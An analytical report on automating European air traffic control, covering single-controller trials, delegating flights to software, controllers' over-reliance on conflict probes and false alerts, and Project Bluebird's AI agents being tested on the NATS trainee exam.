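Averages per aircraft also do not show an effect that favours delegation. The number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the traffic. If a sector with 30 flights and 11 crossing conflicts an hour grew to 40 flights in the same pattern, it would have about 20 conflicts. At the standard times, conflict work would rise from about 26 seconds per flight to about 34. A person who approves every solution therefore has more solutions to check per flight as traffic rises, when time is already short.

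### One controller instead of two

A provider can also use the time that software saves to handle the same traffic with fewer people. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) calls its version single-controller operation, in which one person does the work of both the planner and the tactical controller.

Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues set out three stages in *The Automation Evolves*. First, the usual pair of controllers gets better tools. Then one controller works alone with more tools but still makes every decision. Finally, a "digital co-controller" takes over simple tasks without approval, while showing the human controller everything it does. If the digital controller fails, the sector can return to either earlier stage. Returning to the first stage requires a second controller close by, which reduces the saving.

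DLR tested the second stage in autumn 2023. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which seven German and Austrian controllers managed simulated traffic in a Maastricht sector over north-west Germany. They worked both in pairs and alone, at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity. When alone, they had six extra tools, including some that highlighted conflicts or proposed conflict-free routes, and one that automatically accepted neighbouring sectors' requests that caused no conflict.

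All seven losses of separation happened in the 11 runs with two controllers rather than the 14 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The controllers generally rated their workload between relaxed and comfortable. The clearest change was in radio time. At the higher load, the controller talking to pilots spoke for an average of 608 seconds of the 47 minutes analysed when working in a pair, but 55 seconds when working alone, because most instructions went by data link.

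A saving of about nine minutes supports the case for automating messages first, but it depends on generous assumptions. Every simulated aircraft had data link, and pilots answered about as quickly as they would by voice, whereas Hunger and colleagues give the usual response time today as two minutes. The pairs also worked without data link or the new tools, so the trial cannot separate the effect of removing a person from the effect of adding equipment. A pair with the same equipment might have done even better.

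Hunger and colleagues calculate that if one controller handles 80% of the traffic that two handle together, capacity per controller rises by 60%, a figure they call theoretical. An earlier estimate they cite implies that one controller without extra tools could already handle 62.5% of a pair's traffic. Compared with that baseline, the new equipment adds 28%.

A second trial used two traffic levels, both above 80% of the sector's maximum. Hunger and Materne (2025), in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, report that twelve controllers rated their workload about the same alone as in a pair. But they took significantly longer to answer the on-screen workload questions when alone, the reverse of the first trial. People tend to put off a side task when the main one is demanding, so the slower answers may mean that the controllers had less attention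 to spare than they thought.

Neither trial included DIRC, the digital co-controller, which can carry out some tasks by itself, according to DLR's *The DIRC digital air traffic controller works as part of a team*. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, published ahead of a 2026 trade fair, reports that people safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity in exercises with European controllers. If one person went from 80% to 125% of the same sector's capacity, the time spent on each aircraft would have to fall by 36%. That is plausible if DIRC takes over tasks, but hard to achieve with advice that the controller must check. However, the announcement does not give the number of controllers, the results for a pair of controllers handling the same traffic, or how safety was measured. DIRC is still a research system, and the claim is a good reason to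 run a controlled trial, but there is too little evidence behind it to support a staffing plan.

### Handing over whole flights

A controller who approves the software's solutions works in series with it, since neither can finish the job alone. De Rooij and colleagues proposed that the two work in parallel, with the software fully controlling some flights and the controller the rest, so nobody would need to approve each clearance.

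The gain would be smaller than the share of flights handed over, because the easy flights would go first. The sector in the earlier example handles 30 aircraft an hour, at an average of 84 seconds of controller time each. If software took the simplest 40% of flights, at 50 seconds each, it would remove only 20 seconds from that average. The remaining 64 seconds would allow about 39 aircraft an hour, whereas a planner who assumed that all flights were equally demanding would have predicted 50. If the controller also spent 10 seconds monitoring each delegated flight, capacity would be 37.

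The parallel arrangement stops working when a flight controlled by software conflicts with one controlled by a person. De Rooij and colleagues call this a mixed conflict. In the first experiment, six controllers could accept or change a suggested division of flights, and almost all changed it. Most also rejected a division by area, with software running one sector and a person the next. They preferred to divide flights by how the flights interacted.

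*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) developed this further with controllers from Maastricht. The controllers disagreed about many individual flights but reliably picked out the simplest and the most complex ones. In a final, more realistic simulation, they preferred dividing flights by interactions rather than by traffic streams, and doing so was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the software must be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, or there will be more mixed conflicts. The work showed that the idea is feasible in a simulator but did not test it on live traffic, and de Rooij does not expect full autonomy in the short term.

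### ARGOS and night traffic

The Maastricht centre (MUAC), which controls upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system called ARGOS that would put this division of flights into practice. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) traces ARGOS to the idea of a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning. MUAC chose to automate simple traffic completely and then extend full automation to a wider range of conditions. It decided against automating one function after another for all flights, because that would turn controllers into monitors and [harm their skill and attention](#).

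ARGOS would also advise controllers on complex traffic. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that shows all the conflict-free solutions, proposes the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, executes them itself. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, writes that these solutions should send each flight directly to its exit point where possible, let it climb early and descend late, and keep it in the sector. To allow for uncertainty, they must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. ARGOS would therefore have to widen a gap of 6 miles predicted for eight minutes ahead, even though that gap would be legal. After sending a clearance by data link, the system would compare it with the height or route that the aircraft reports back.

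Few sectors are full at night, so ARGOS would save working hours and routine effort then without adding capacity. If a controller must stay at the desk, ready to take over, the saving is limited to the hours of any colleagues who can go home. Daytime use could add capacity, but level overflights are usually the easiest flights to delegate, and 80% of MUAC's traffic was climbing or descending in 2019.

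Eurocontrol outlined operations for December 2028 in which basic and complex traffic would be handled separately. In the tender *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*, which closed on 22 June 2026, it was still seeking a programmer for the controllers' interface. ARGOS was therefore still in development in mid-2026.

### Control without sectors

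Flight-centric control divides flights among people in a similar way. It merges many sectors into one large area, and each controller follows assigned flights across it. This evens out the workload and removes many handovers, but two aircraft in conflict may have different controllers. An algorithm then selects the flight that a manoeuvre would disrupt least, and that flight's controller must move it.

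In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, Finck reports that simulations support flight-centric control with controllers working in pairs or alone. In a November 2024 simulation, DLR and the Ukrainian air traffic service merged 21 upper sectors into one area, with two teams of five controllers. Finck acknowledges that flight-centric control can increase capacity or reduce the number of controllers, but not both at once, and proposes adding a digital controller to achieve both.

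That step is still a plan. It needs rules for dividing flights between people and software, and a better data link than the current one, which sends only single manoeuvres and is too slow for urgent instructions. It also requires settling who is liable for a bad decision that no controller could have stopped.

### The argument from staff shortages

Supporters of these designs argue that Europe cannot find enough controllers. Eurocontrol's *Performance Review Report 2024* estimates that delays related to air traffic management averaged 2.13 minutes per flight that year, the worst in decades, and cost airspace users about €2.8 billion. Hunger and colleagues name the lack of controllers as a main reason for the capacity shortfall. Gerdes and colleagues add that the job demands such rare skills that hiring more people is not feasible. If they are right, each controller must handle more traffic,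 and the capacity calculation shows that advice can contribute only part of the increase.

The controller shortage has causes that automation does not address. Finck attributes part of it to staff cuts and to bans on recruitment and training during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021. Providers can reverse such decisions. They can also make better use of their existing controllers, who are normally approved for only certain sectors and cannot simply move to a busier one. DLR's *IFAV3* describes a three-year European project to let controllers be approved for more sectors, with new tools and simpler procedures. Better rosters could also help, as could having one planner serve several tactical controllers.

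When a sector has too few staff, flow limits are the remaining safeguard. They protect safety but delay flights, so they suit a temporary shortage better than a lasting one. Because providers can limit traffic, a shortage never forces them to use automation before it is ready.

Timing weakens the staffing argument further. ARGOS is still in development and DIRC is a research system, so neither can fill this year's rosters. Delegated automation may still be worthwhile if traffic keeps growing faster than the workforce, but its business case should assume that providers have already fixed recruitment and rostering, and should include the people needed to [take traffic back if the automation fails](#).

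Single-controller operation could help sooner, mostly outside peak hours. Suppose a sector is open for 16 hours a day and needs two controllers throughout, for a total of 32 controller-hours. If one person could manage the 12 quieter hours, the total would fall to 20, though the provider would still need two people on duty for the four busiest hours. Working alone also has risks. Hunger and colleagues note that a lone controller's high workload contributed to the mid-air collision at Überlingen one night in 2002.

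### Which benefits need which automation

The table gives the least automation that each benefit appears to need.

| Benefit | Least automation needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delays at a known bottleneck | Advice | Operational records, strongest at Heathrow |
| A few more aircraft per sector | Advice that is quick to check | Task-time estimates, and operational figures without a baseline |
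| Much less time on the radio | Software that sends approved instructions by data link | A simulation in which every aircraft had data link |
| One controller instead of two, at up to 80% of declared capacity | Advice, data link and automatic acceptance of simple requests | A simulation with seven controllers |
| One controller at or above declared capacity | Delegated automation of simple tasks | Simulator exercises with few published details |
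| More flights than a person can approve one by one | Delegated automation of whole flights | Small simulator experiments |
| Night traffic that needs little attention from the controller on duty | Delegated automation within a narrow operating envelope | A system still in development |
| Open sectors with nobody ready to take over | Full autonomy | No trials of these designs |

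## How advice changes the controller's performance

Every design short of full autonomy relies on a person to catch at least some of the software's mistakes. In an advisory system, controllers also make every decision. They should find the conflicts that a faulty conflict probe misses if they search the traffic as carefully as they did without it, but experiments suggest that people often search less carefully when they have such a tool.

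### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a conflict probe misses 1 conflict in 1,000, and a controller working without it misses 1 in 100. Both figures are illustrative. The sector misses a conflict when the probe stays silent and the controller also fails to notice:

joint miss rate = software's miss rate × controller's miss rate when the software is silent

If the controller and the probe make mistakes independently, the controller still misses 1 in 100 of the conflicts that the probe fails to flag, and both miss 1 in 100,000 conflicts. But a controller who relies on the probe may barely look at pairs it has not flagged. If that controller misses half of what the probe misses, both miss 1 in 2,000 conflicts, which is 50 times the rate for independent mistakes but still 20 times better than the controller alone.

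| Situation | Conflicts missed out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Controller without the probe | 1,000 |
| Probe and controller make independent mistakes | 1 |
| Controller misses half of what the probe misses | 50 |
| The same, and the controller also overlooks 1 warning in 1,000 | 150 |
| A weaker probe misses 1 in 50, and the controller misses 60% of those | 1,200 |

The formula assumes that the controller acts on every warning. Overlooking 1 warning in 1,000 adds about 100 missed conflicts, twice as many as reliance on the probe adds. If the probe is weak enough, relying on it can leave a sector worse off than having no probe.

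The controller and the probe can also miss the same conflict when the controller isn't relying on the probe, because some conflicts are hard for both. For instance, both may be working from the same wrong height in a flight plan. Suppose that 1% of conflicts are hard, and that the probe misses a tenth of these and no others. The controller misses half of the hard conflicts, with or without the probe, and about 1 in 200 of the easy ones. Overall, the probe still misses 1 in 1,000 conflicts and the controller 1 in 100, but both miss the same conflict again in 1 case in 2,000.

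Reliance and hard conflicts need different remedies. Telling controllers to be more vigilant would do little about hard conflicts, but a probe that uses different data might help. To find out which problem it has, a provider can test controllers without the probe on conflicts that the probe missed. If they miss those conflicts as often as controllers with the probe do, reliance is not the cause.

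### Reliance in experiments

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulations of free flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share responsibility for decisions. In the first experiment, a reliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

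The usual explanation is complacency, or checking a system too little because it nearly always works. A complacent controller may also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of where the traffic is and what it is about to do.

More automation might make controllers perform worse when they have to take over from it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) takes this prediction from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked systems by how much of the work they did. More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), but also with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller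 trees fall harder.

Six of the experiments compared software that only gathered or analysed information with software that helped to choose or carry out an action. Among these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is weaker evidence for stopping before software recommends anything than it looks, because only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. A rank correlation also measures only how consistently performance falls, not how far.

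Only three of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used experts. The meta-analysis counted only statistically significant differences, and it scored Metzger and Parasuraman's study as zero for both routine performance and breakdowns. The harm that study found in experienced controllers may therefore be small or uncertain.

Griffiths and colleagues ran their own test with 204 undergraduates, who each controlled simulated traffic for 90 minutes. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts itself by having one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. For the other half, it coloured every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the students had to decide which pairs would come too close. In both groups, the software failed on 6 of the 30 conflicts.

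Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it had missed. That delay would bring the two airliners in the earlier crossing example about 2.3 miles closer together. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they fixed.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. Students were 1.75 times less likely to fix a conflict the software had missed when their workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue was one point above average. Students who trusted the software more than usual were more likely to fix its misses, but an earlier experiment by the same researchers had linked rising trust to slower responses. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor way to detect over-reliance.

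### When highlighting fails

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants software that highlighted conflicts and near misses, software that resolved conflicts, or both. The automation failed once. Participants who had only the highlighting software were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure than those who had only the resolving software. The lumberjack effect would suggest the opposite, because a conflict probe only points out pairs of aircraft and its failures should therefore be fairly easy to handle.

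Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so an aircraft without a highlight seemed safe. This is the danger in the joint error calculation, and it arose with the kind of tool that many planners would consider a cautious first step.

The two functions worked well together as long as the highlighting was right. When only the resolving software failed, participants who also had highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those without it, and their miss rate was 8 points lower. When both failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving software alone. A second display is therefore a useful check only if it tends to fail at different times from the first, and two tools that read the same flight plan may give a controller the same wrong answer.

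The number of failures may explain why Bowden and colleagues found such large differences in misses while Griffiths and colleagues found none between their two groups. Software that fails on one conflict in five gives people good reason to keep checking. A probe in operational use fails much less often, so a single failure is the more realistic test. But controllers have years of practice in scanning traffic, so nobody should apply the 42 points directly to a control room. A provider needs to repeat the experiment with its own controllers and a single unexpected failure.

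### False alerts and ignored warnings

Relying on the software is a problem when it gives no warning. When it warns too often, controllers may stop responding, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The best field evidence comes from short-term conflict alerts, which have been in service for decades.

The FAA asked for a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared automation data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres and 44% of those in terminal facilities. None of these cases involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft separated.

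When controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the software's alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but give the controller no useful information. They recommended a "snooze" function that silences an alert until the situation changes, and alerts that become more obvious as the danger grows.

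In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry wolf effect, in which false alerts lead people to distrust true ones. Of 495 alerts at en route centres, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered where false ones were more common, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Their conference paper from the same project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that centres with higher false alert rates did not have more losses of separation.

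These results are reassuring, but the samples are too small to rule out an error rate high enough to matter. Zero errors in roughly 300 unanswered alerts is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 100. In the joint error calculation, overlooking 1 genuine warning in 1,000 tripled the number of missed conflicts.

Alerts must become useless at some point if too many are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) covers 315 short-term alerts from West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. In 229 cases, the system had combined radar and satellite-based position reports badly, so one aircraft appeared as two and set off an alert against itself. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft.

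About a quarter of the 26 controllers surveyed said they inhibited these alerts, and 73% said false alerts increased their workload. Diack and colleagues found no incidents in the period, but with only two genuine alerts in 11 months, controllers had almost no chance to miss one. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some providers to deactivate safety systems completely.

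False warnings are harder to avoid in a conflict probe because it looks much further ahead, and many of URET's users paid little attention to its warnings. Designers of a new probe should therefore set its sensitivity by how many warnings controllers find worth acting on, as well as by how many conflicts it catches.

### Safe options or one recommendation

Advice on resolving a conflict can be a solution-space display, which leaves the choice to the controller, or a single recommendation. Some solution-space displays, including Maastricht's LORD tool, cover both headings and speeds. Others mark the dangerous stretches of an aircraft's planned track, or show where the controller could add a waypoint to route the aircraft around the traffic.

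According to *Solution space path planning*, experiments have found that such displays support controllers well, largely because they are easy to interpret. But they don't necessarily make traffic more efficient, and controllers who use them often miss the best solution. A display that allows only one extra waypoint, for example, may produce a poor route when several aircraft are in the way.

A single recommendation can be better and quicker to use, but the controller has to judge a plan they didn't make. The meta-analysis gives some reason to leave the choice to the controller, on the theory that people remember and understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves. Bowden and colleagues' experiment suggests this protection has limits. If bad data leaves a dangerous heading unshaded, the controller may choose it as readily as they would accept a bad recommendation.

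In a CANSO article, Trampitsch-Vink argues that automation should display its assumptions and its confidence in the data, so that people can see when radar coverage has degraded or an aircraft's speed is unusual.

A tool can also show a recommendation inside the solution space, where the controller can compare it with the alternatives. In a Dutch sector, the algorithm in *Solution space path planning* finds a conflict-free route in an average of 3.69 milliseconds, fast enough to update the route as the controller tries out ideas. Its developers have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better than those of other algorithms.

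### Advice in the controller's own style

Two controllers may solve the same conflict differently, so advice that suits one may annoy the other. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied whether controllers would more readily accept automation that was adapted to them individually. Strategic conformance, a concept Westin developed with Borst and Hilburn, is the match between how software solves a problem and how a particular controller would. For a controller who prefers turning aircraft to changing their altitude, a conforming tool would propose a turn where possible.

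A provider can cheaply test whether controllers more readily accept advice that matches their own style. It records how each controller resolves a set of simulated conflicts, then presents the same traffic some weeks later, disguised so that the controller won't recognise it. The recommendations are presented as the computer's, but half are the controller's own earlier solutions and half are equally safe solutions from colleagues. Any difference in acceptance then comes from the style of the advice, not its quality.

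Getting controllers to accept more advice is useful only if the advice is good. Software that learns a controller's habits may also learn the controller's blind spots. The two will then tend to make the same mistakes, so a bad solution is more likely to get past both. A safer design would first identify the safe solutions without considering anyone's habits, then use the controller's preferences only to choose among them.

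### Explanations and the time they take

Trampitsch-Vink says that controllers who cannot see why a tool recommends an action will either under-use the tool or trust it too much. A short explanation, such as "turn right: passes 7 miles behind, no other traffic for ten minutes", lets the controller check the reason against the screen, which is easier than working out the solution again.

Reading an explanation of each recommendation takes time. For the controller in the earlier example who only approves clearances, an extra 4 seconds per approval would cut capacity from 56 flights an hour to 44. Explanations that appear only on request would take less time, but tired or busy controllers, who most need to check, may be the least likely to ask for them. One compromise is to display the explanation automatically only when the recommendation is unusual or the data are poor.

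An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing, so a trial should measure its effect on good and bad advice separately. *Transparent systems, opaque results* provides a useful model. In one experiment, only some participants saw how confident the software was in its recommendation, and the researchers compared compliance separately for correct and incorrect advice. An explanation that raises acceptance of both equally is persuading controllers without helping them tell good advice from bad. A useful explanation should raise acceptance of correct advice and lower acceptance of wrong advice, and the provider should weigh that improvement against the seconds the explanation adds.

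### Practice without the tool

In simulated air traffic control, people who are better at detecting conflicts by hand also respond faster and more accurately when detection software fails. Much of the difference in how people respond has other causes, so practice can only partly prepare them for a failure. But manual detection skill is likely to fade if software finds nearly all conflicts, and new controllers who train with the software may never fully acquire that skill.

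The simplest form of practice is to switch the probe off for part of a shift. With the illustrative figures above, a controller misses 1 conflict in 2,000 with the probe and 1 in 100 without it, so each hour of live practice carries 20 times the usual risk of a miss. A simulator avoids that risk. Another option is to keep the probe running but hide its output during quiet periods, showing a warning only if the controller has not acted by a set time.

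According to Trampitsch-Vink, Austro Control trains its controllers for the ways tools fail as well as for normal operation. Trampitsch-Vink also recommends supplementing longer classroom sessions with ten-minute drills. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so a provider should test controllers' manual detection before introducing a tool, repeat the test every few months, and increase the practice if scores fall.

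### Who should handle the routine traffic

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, objects more broadly to much of today's automation. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) criticises "left over" design, in which software handles routine work and returns rare, complex situations to people. Its fuller guidance, the *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024), takes the argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks tend to be urgent and difficult, and people who have spent months watching software do the rest are out of practice at them.

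IFATCA instead proposes a joint cognitive human-machine system, in which designers would treat controllers, procedures and software as one system and judge how well it copes with surprises. Software would offer information and recommendations while controllers kept actively controlling traffic. IFATCA would accept extra workload from a new tool only if it tangibly improved safety. It also advises against using levels of automation at all, because it believes they make removing the person the goal.

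The guidance goes too far when it argues that automation can exist only where people fully control its context, which is impossible in aviation. A narrow operating envelope is meant to limit how much context the software must handle. But the warning about lost skill fits the experimental evidence, and IFATCA's members know the work better than most designers do, though they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

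Supporters of automating routine traffic can reply that advice on every flight also turns controllers into monitors. Maastricht's planners shared IFATCA's worry, but it led them to the opposite design in ARGOS, which is meant to take over simple flights completely. On this view, a controller who separates difficult traffic all day stays in better practice than one who spends the day approving proposals.

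The two sides disagree less if the hard cases are common. In a sector with 11 crossing conflicts an hour, a controller who spends six hours a day at the desk resolves 66 conflicts a day without automation. If software takes the simplest 40% of flights, dozens may remain. If it resolves 95% of all conflicts, only about three remain, and IFATCA's objection applies in full. A proposal for delegated automation should therefore state how many conflicts each controller will still resolve by hand in a normal week. Maastricht's night traffic would leave very few, so controllers on those shifts would also need regular daytime work.

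A steady supply of hard cases can tire controllers, because they lose the relief that easy flights give them. According to Trampitsch-Vink, Austro Control's studies found that complex tasks sharpen controllers' focus at first but later increase fatigue and the risk of error if breaks are too short. If software takes all the easy flights, controllers may need longer breaks, which would use up some of the staff time the software saves.

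### What to log in service

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses "misuse" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" to mean rejecting correct advice. An acceptance rate alone does not measure either. Controllers may accept 99% of recommendations because the tool is excellent or because they have stopped checking.

The acceptance rate is much more informative when combined with the tool's accuracy. If 95% of recommendations are correct and controllers accept 99%, they reject only one in every hundred, so they accept at least four of the five wrong ones. If they accept only 60%, they reject at least 35 of the 95 correct ones.

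Analysts need to replay the traffic and project what would have happened without the controller's action to know which advice was correct. A controller who acts on a warning prevents the conflict, so the warning may look false in the radar record.

| Record | Possible sign of over-reliance | Possible sign of disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each recommendation, the controller's decision and the result of the replay | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
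| Time from recommendation to decision | Approvals too quick to include a check | Quick rejections, followed by a similar manual solution |
| Warnings opened, silenced or left unanswered | Little manual searching between warnings | Genuine warnings silenced or left |
| Conflicts that the software missed, and when the controller acted | Later action than before the tool arrived | No clear sign |
| Conflicts resolved before any warning | A falling share | A steady share, with warnings rarely opened |

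It is especially important to track how often controllers act before an alert. They usually did so in the FAA's study, so a steady decline after a rollout would suggest that they have begun to wait for the software. Each record should also include the traffic level, the controller's time on duty and the software version. Otherwise analysts may blame controllers for problems caused by a bad update, or blame the software for problems caused by a badly planned roster.

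Even complete logs will contain few of the most important cases, which are the conflicts the software misses. A centre with 20,000 conflicts a year and a probe that misses 1 in 1,000 would have only 20 to study. If controllers failed to notice 4 of them one year and 7 the next, the change could easily be chance. Simulators can supply more cases. If each of 50 controllers meets four hidden failures a year during refresher training, the centre gets 200 observations of how often controllers fail to notice such conflicts.

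*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a short exercise that providers could adapt. Participants controlled dense en route traffic for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with extensive automation that malfunctioned. A provider should vary the order and include some sessions in which nothing fails. If controllers know that the malfunction always comes in the last eight minutes, they will watch for it, and their results will make the tool look safer than it is.

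## Testing an automated controller before it handles live traffic

Experiments with advisory tools measure how often people catch the software's mistakes. Before a provider lets software issue clearances by itself, it also needs to know what mistakes the software makes and how often. It can find out in five steps: simulation, examination by instructors, replay of recorded traffic, shadow mode, and supervised advice in one sector.

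Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is a well-documented attempt to work through these steps. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 specialists are developing AI agents (programs that choose clearances). By early 2026 the project had published results from simulation and examination, and tried an agent on recorded traffic.

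### Simulating London's airspace

The agents practise in BluebirdDT, a digital twin of the airspace controlled by the London Area Control Centre. A digital twin is a simulation that uses data from a real system to match it closely. According to Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, BluebirdDT draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records include each flight's position about every six seconds, its flight plan and the clearances it received. The twin can replay a flight along its recorded path or simulate how it would respond to an agent's clearances.

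If every simulated Boeing 737 descended the same way, an agent could learn exact paths that real aircraft never repeat. The twin therefore takes Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance and replaces its fixed speed, thrust and drag with values drawn at random from patterns in recorded flights. It keeps the model's energy equations so that the results remain physically plausible. Agents can see the forecast wind, but the wind that moves the aircraft is different and hidden from them. The simulated pilots can also respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

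Pepper and colleagues checked the twin's predictions against a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet a minute in descent rate, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet a minute for the standard model. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. An agent that relies on a single predicted path can therefore make a dangerous choice even if its logic is perfect.

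The twin also has to reproduce the exercises of NATS's training college, because the agents take the same exam as human trainees. The developers fed trainees' recorded clearances into the twin and compared the aircraft's paths with those from the college's simulator. Instructors advised that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exam exercises, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits. The limits are generous, since two errors of 2.5 miles in opposite directions could close a 5-mile gap. However, the average errors were about a quarter of a mile sideways and less than 40 feet vertically.

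Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that would justify relying on the digital twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, but they do not yet claim to have all of it. The twin cannot represent holding patterns or conditional clearances, such as a speed that applies from 12 miles before a waypoint. It treats an instruction to fly at 250 knots or more as one to fly at exactly 250. The developers also exclude data from emergency, military and police flights.

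The main advantage of simulation is the amount of traffic it can cover. The twin can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so a year of traffic takes roughly a week. Developers can find gross errors quickly and repeat every test after each change. But they will not find failures that the simulation leaves out, however long they run it.

### How the agents choose clearances

Hawk, the first of two agents to take the exam, uses a decision tree with rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time flights spend below their cruising level. If one aircraft must climb through the level of another that is descending, Hawk may turn both so that they pass at a safe distance.

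Falcon treats the same task as an optimisation problem. It describes each flight's plan as a series of waypoints and heights, creates many variations, and scores them for safety, efficiency and whether the flight leaves the sector as agreed. It then makes small changes to the best ones and repeats the process until it has a good plan. Falcon can find efficient routes that no controller would think of, but this makes its behaviour harder for controllers to recognise.

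A newer agent, Mallard, checks each plan by simulation before issuing any of it. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes. Every few seconds, Mallard goes through these steps:

1. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, with each aircraft following its most efficient plan.
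2. It finds the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's headings, speeds, and climbs or descents.
3. It tries the first manoeuvre on a ranked list for that kind of conflict, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again.
4. If another conflict remains or appears, it tries to resolve that too. After three changes without success, it goes back and tries the next manoeuvre on the list.

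A plan must also keep aircraft apart if the wind changes, pilots respond slowly or the radio fails for 15 minutes. If no plan passes, Mallard separates the aircraft by height instead. Kent and colleagues have so far reported only walkthroughs with controllers and early tests on simplified traffic.

Bluebird also has a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, its inputs include the distances, bearings and height differences between aircraft. A small neural network turns these into a probability for each possible turn or change of level. Training rewards the agent for keeping aircraft separated and near their planned routes, and for avoiding frequent small corrections. If the rewards give too little weight to a rare danger, the agent can learn to handle it badly every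 time.

How useful a failed test is for fixing an agent depends on the agent's design. Hawk's developers can trace a bad clearance to a rule and change that rule. Retraining a neural network to fix one fault may change its behaviour in other situations, so earlier test results become weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Taking the trainees' exam

Good scores in simulation show only that an agent does well on the measures its developers chose. To get an outside judgement, Bluebird adapted the five-month basic course that all new NATS trainees take into Machine Basic Training. The agents practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The exam has three different 30-minute exercises, which the developers keep hidden from the agents.

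Instructors grade each exercise, and a separate assessor reads their reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each competency. A candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. Human trainees are also graded on communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. Bluebird left these out because the agents send instructions straight to the simulator instead of speaking on the radio. The assessor's decisions, from *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, were as follows.

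| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling: giving accurate, timely instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning: preparing for future traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination: handing flights over as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

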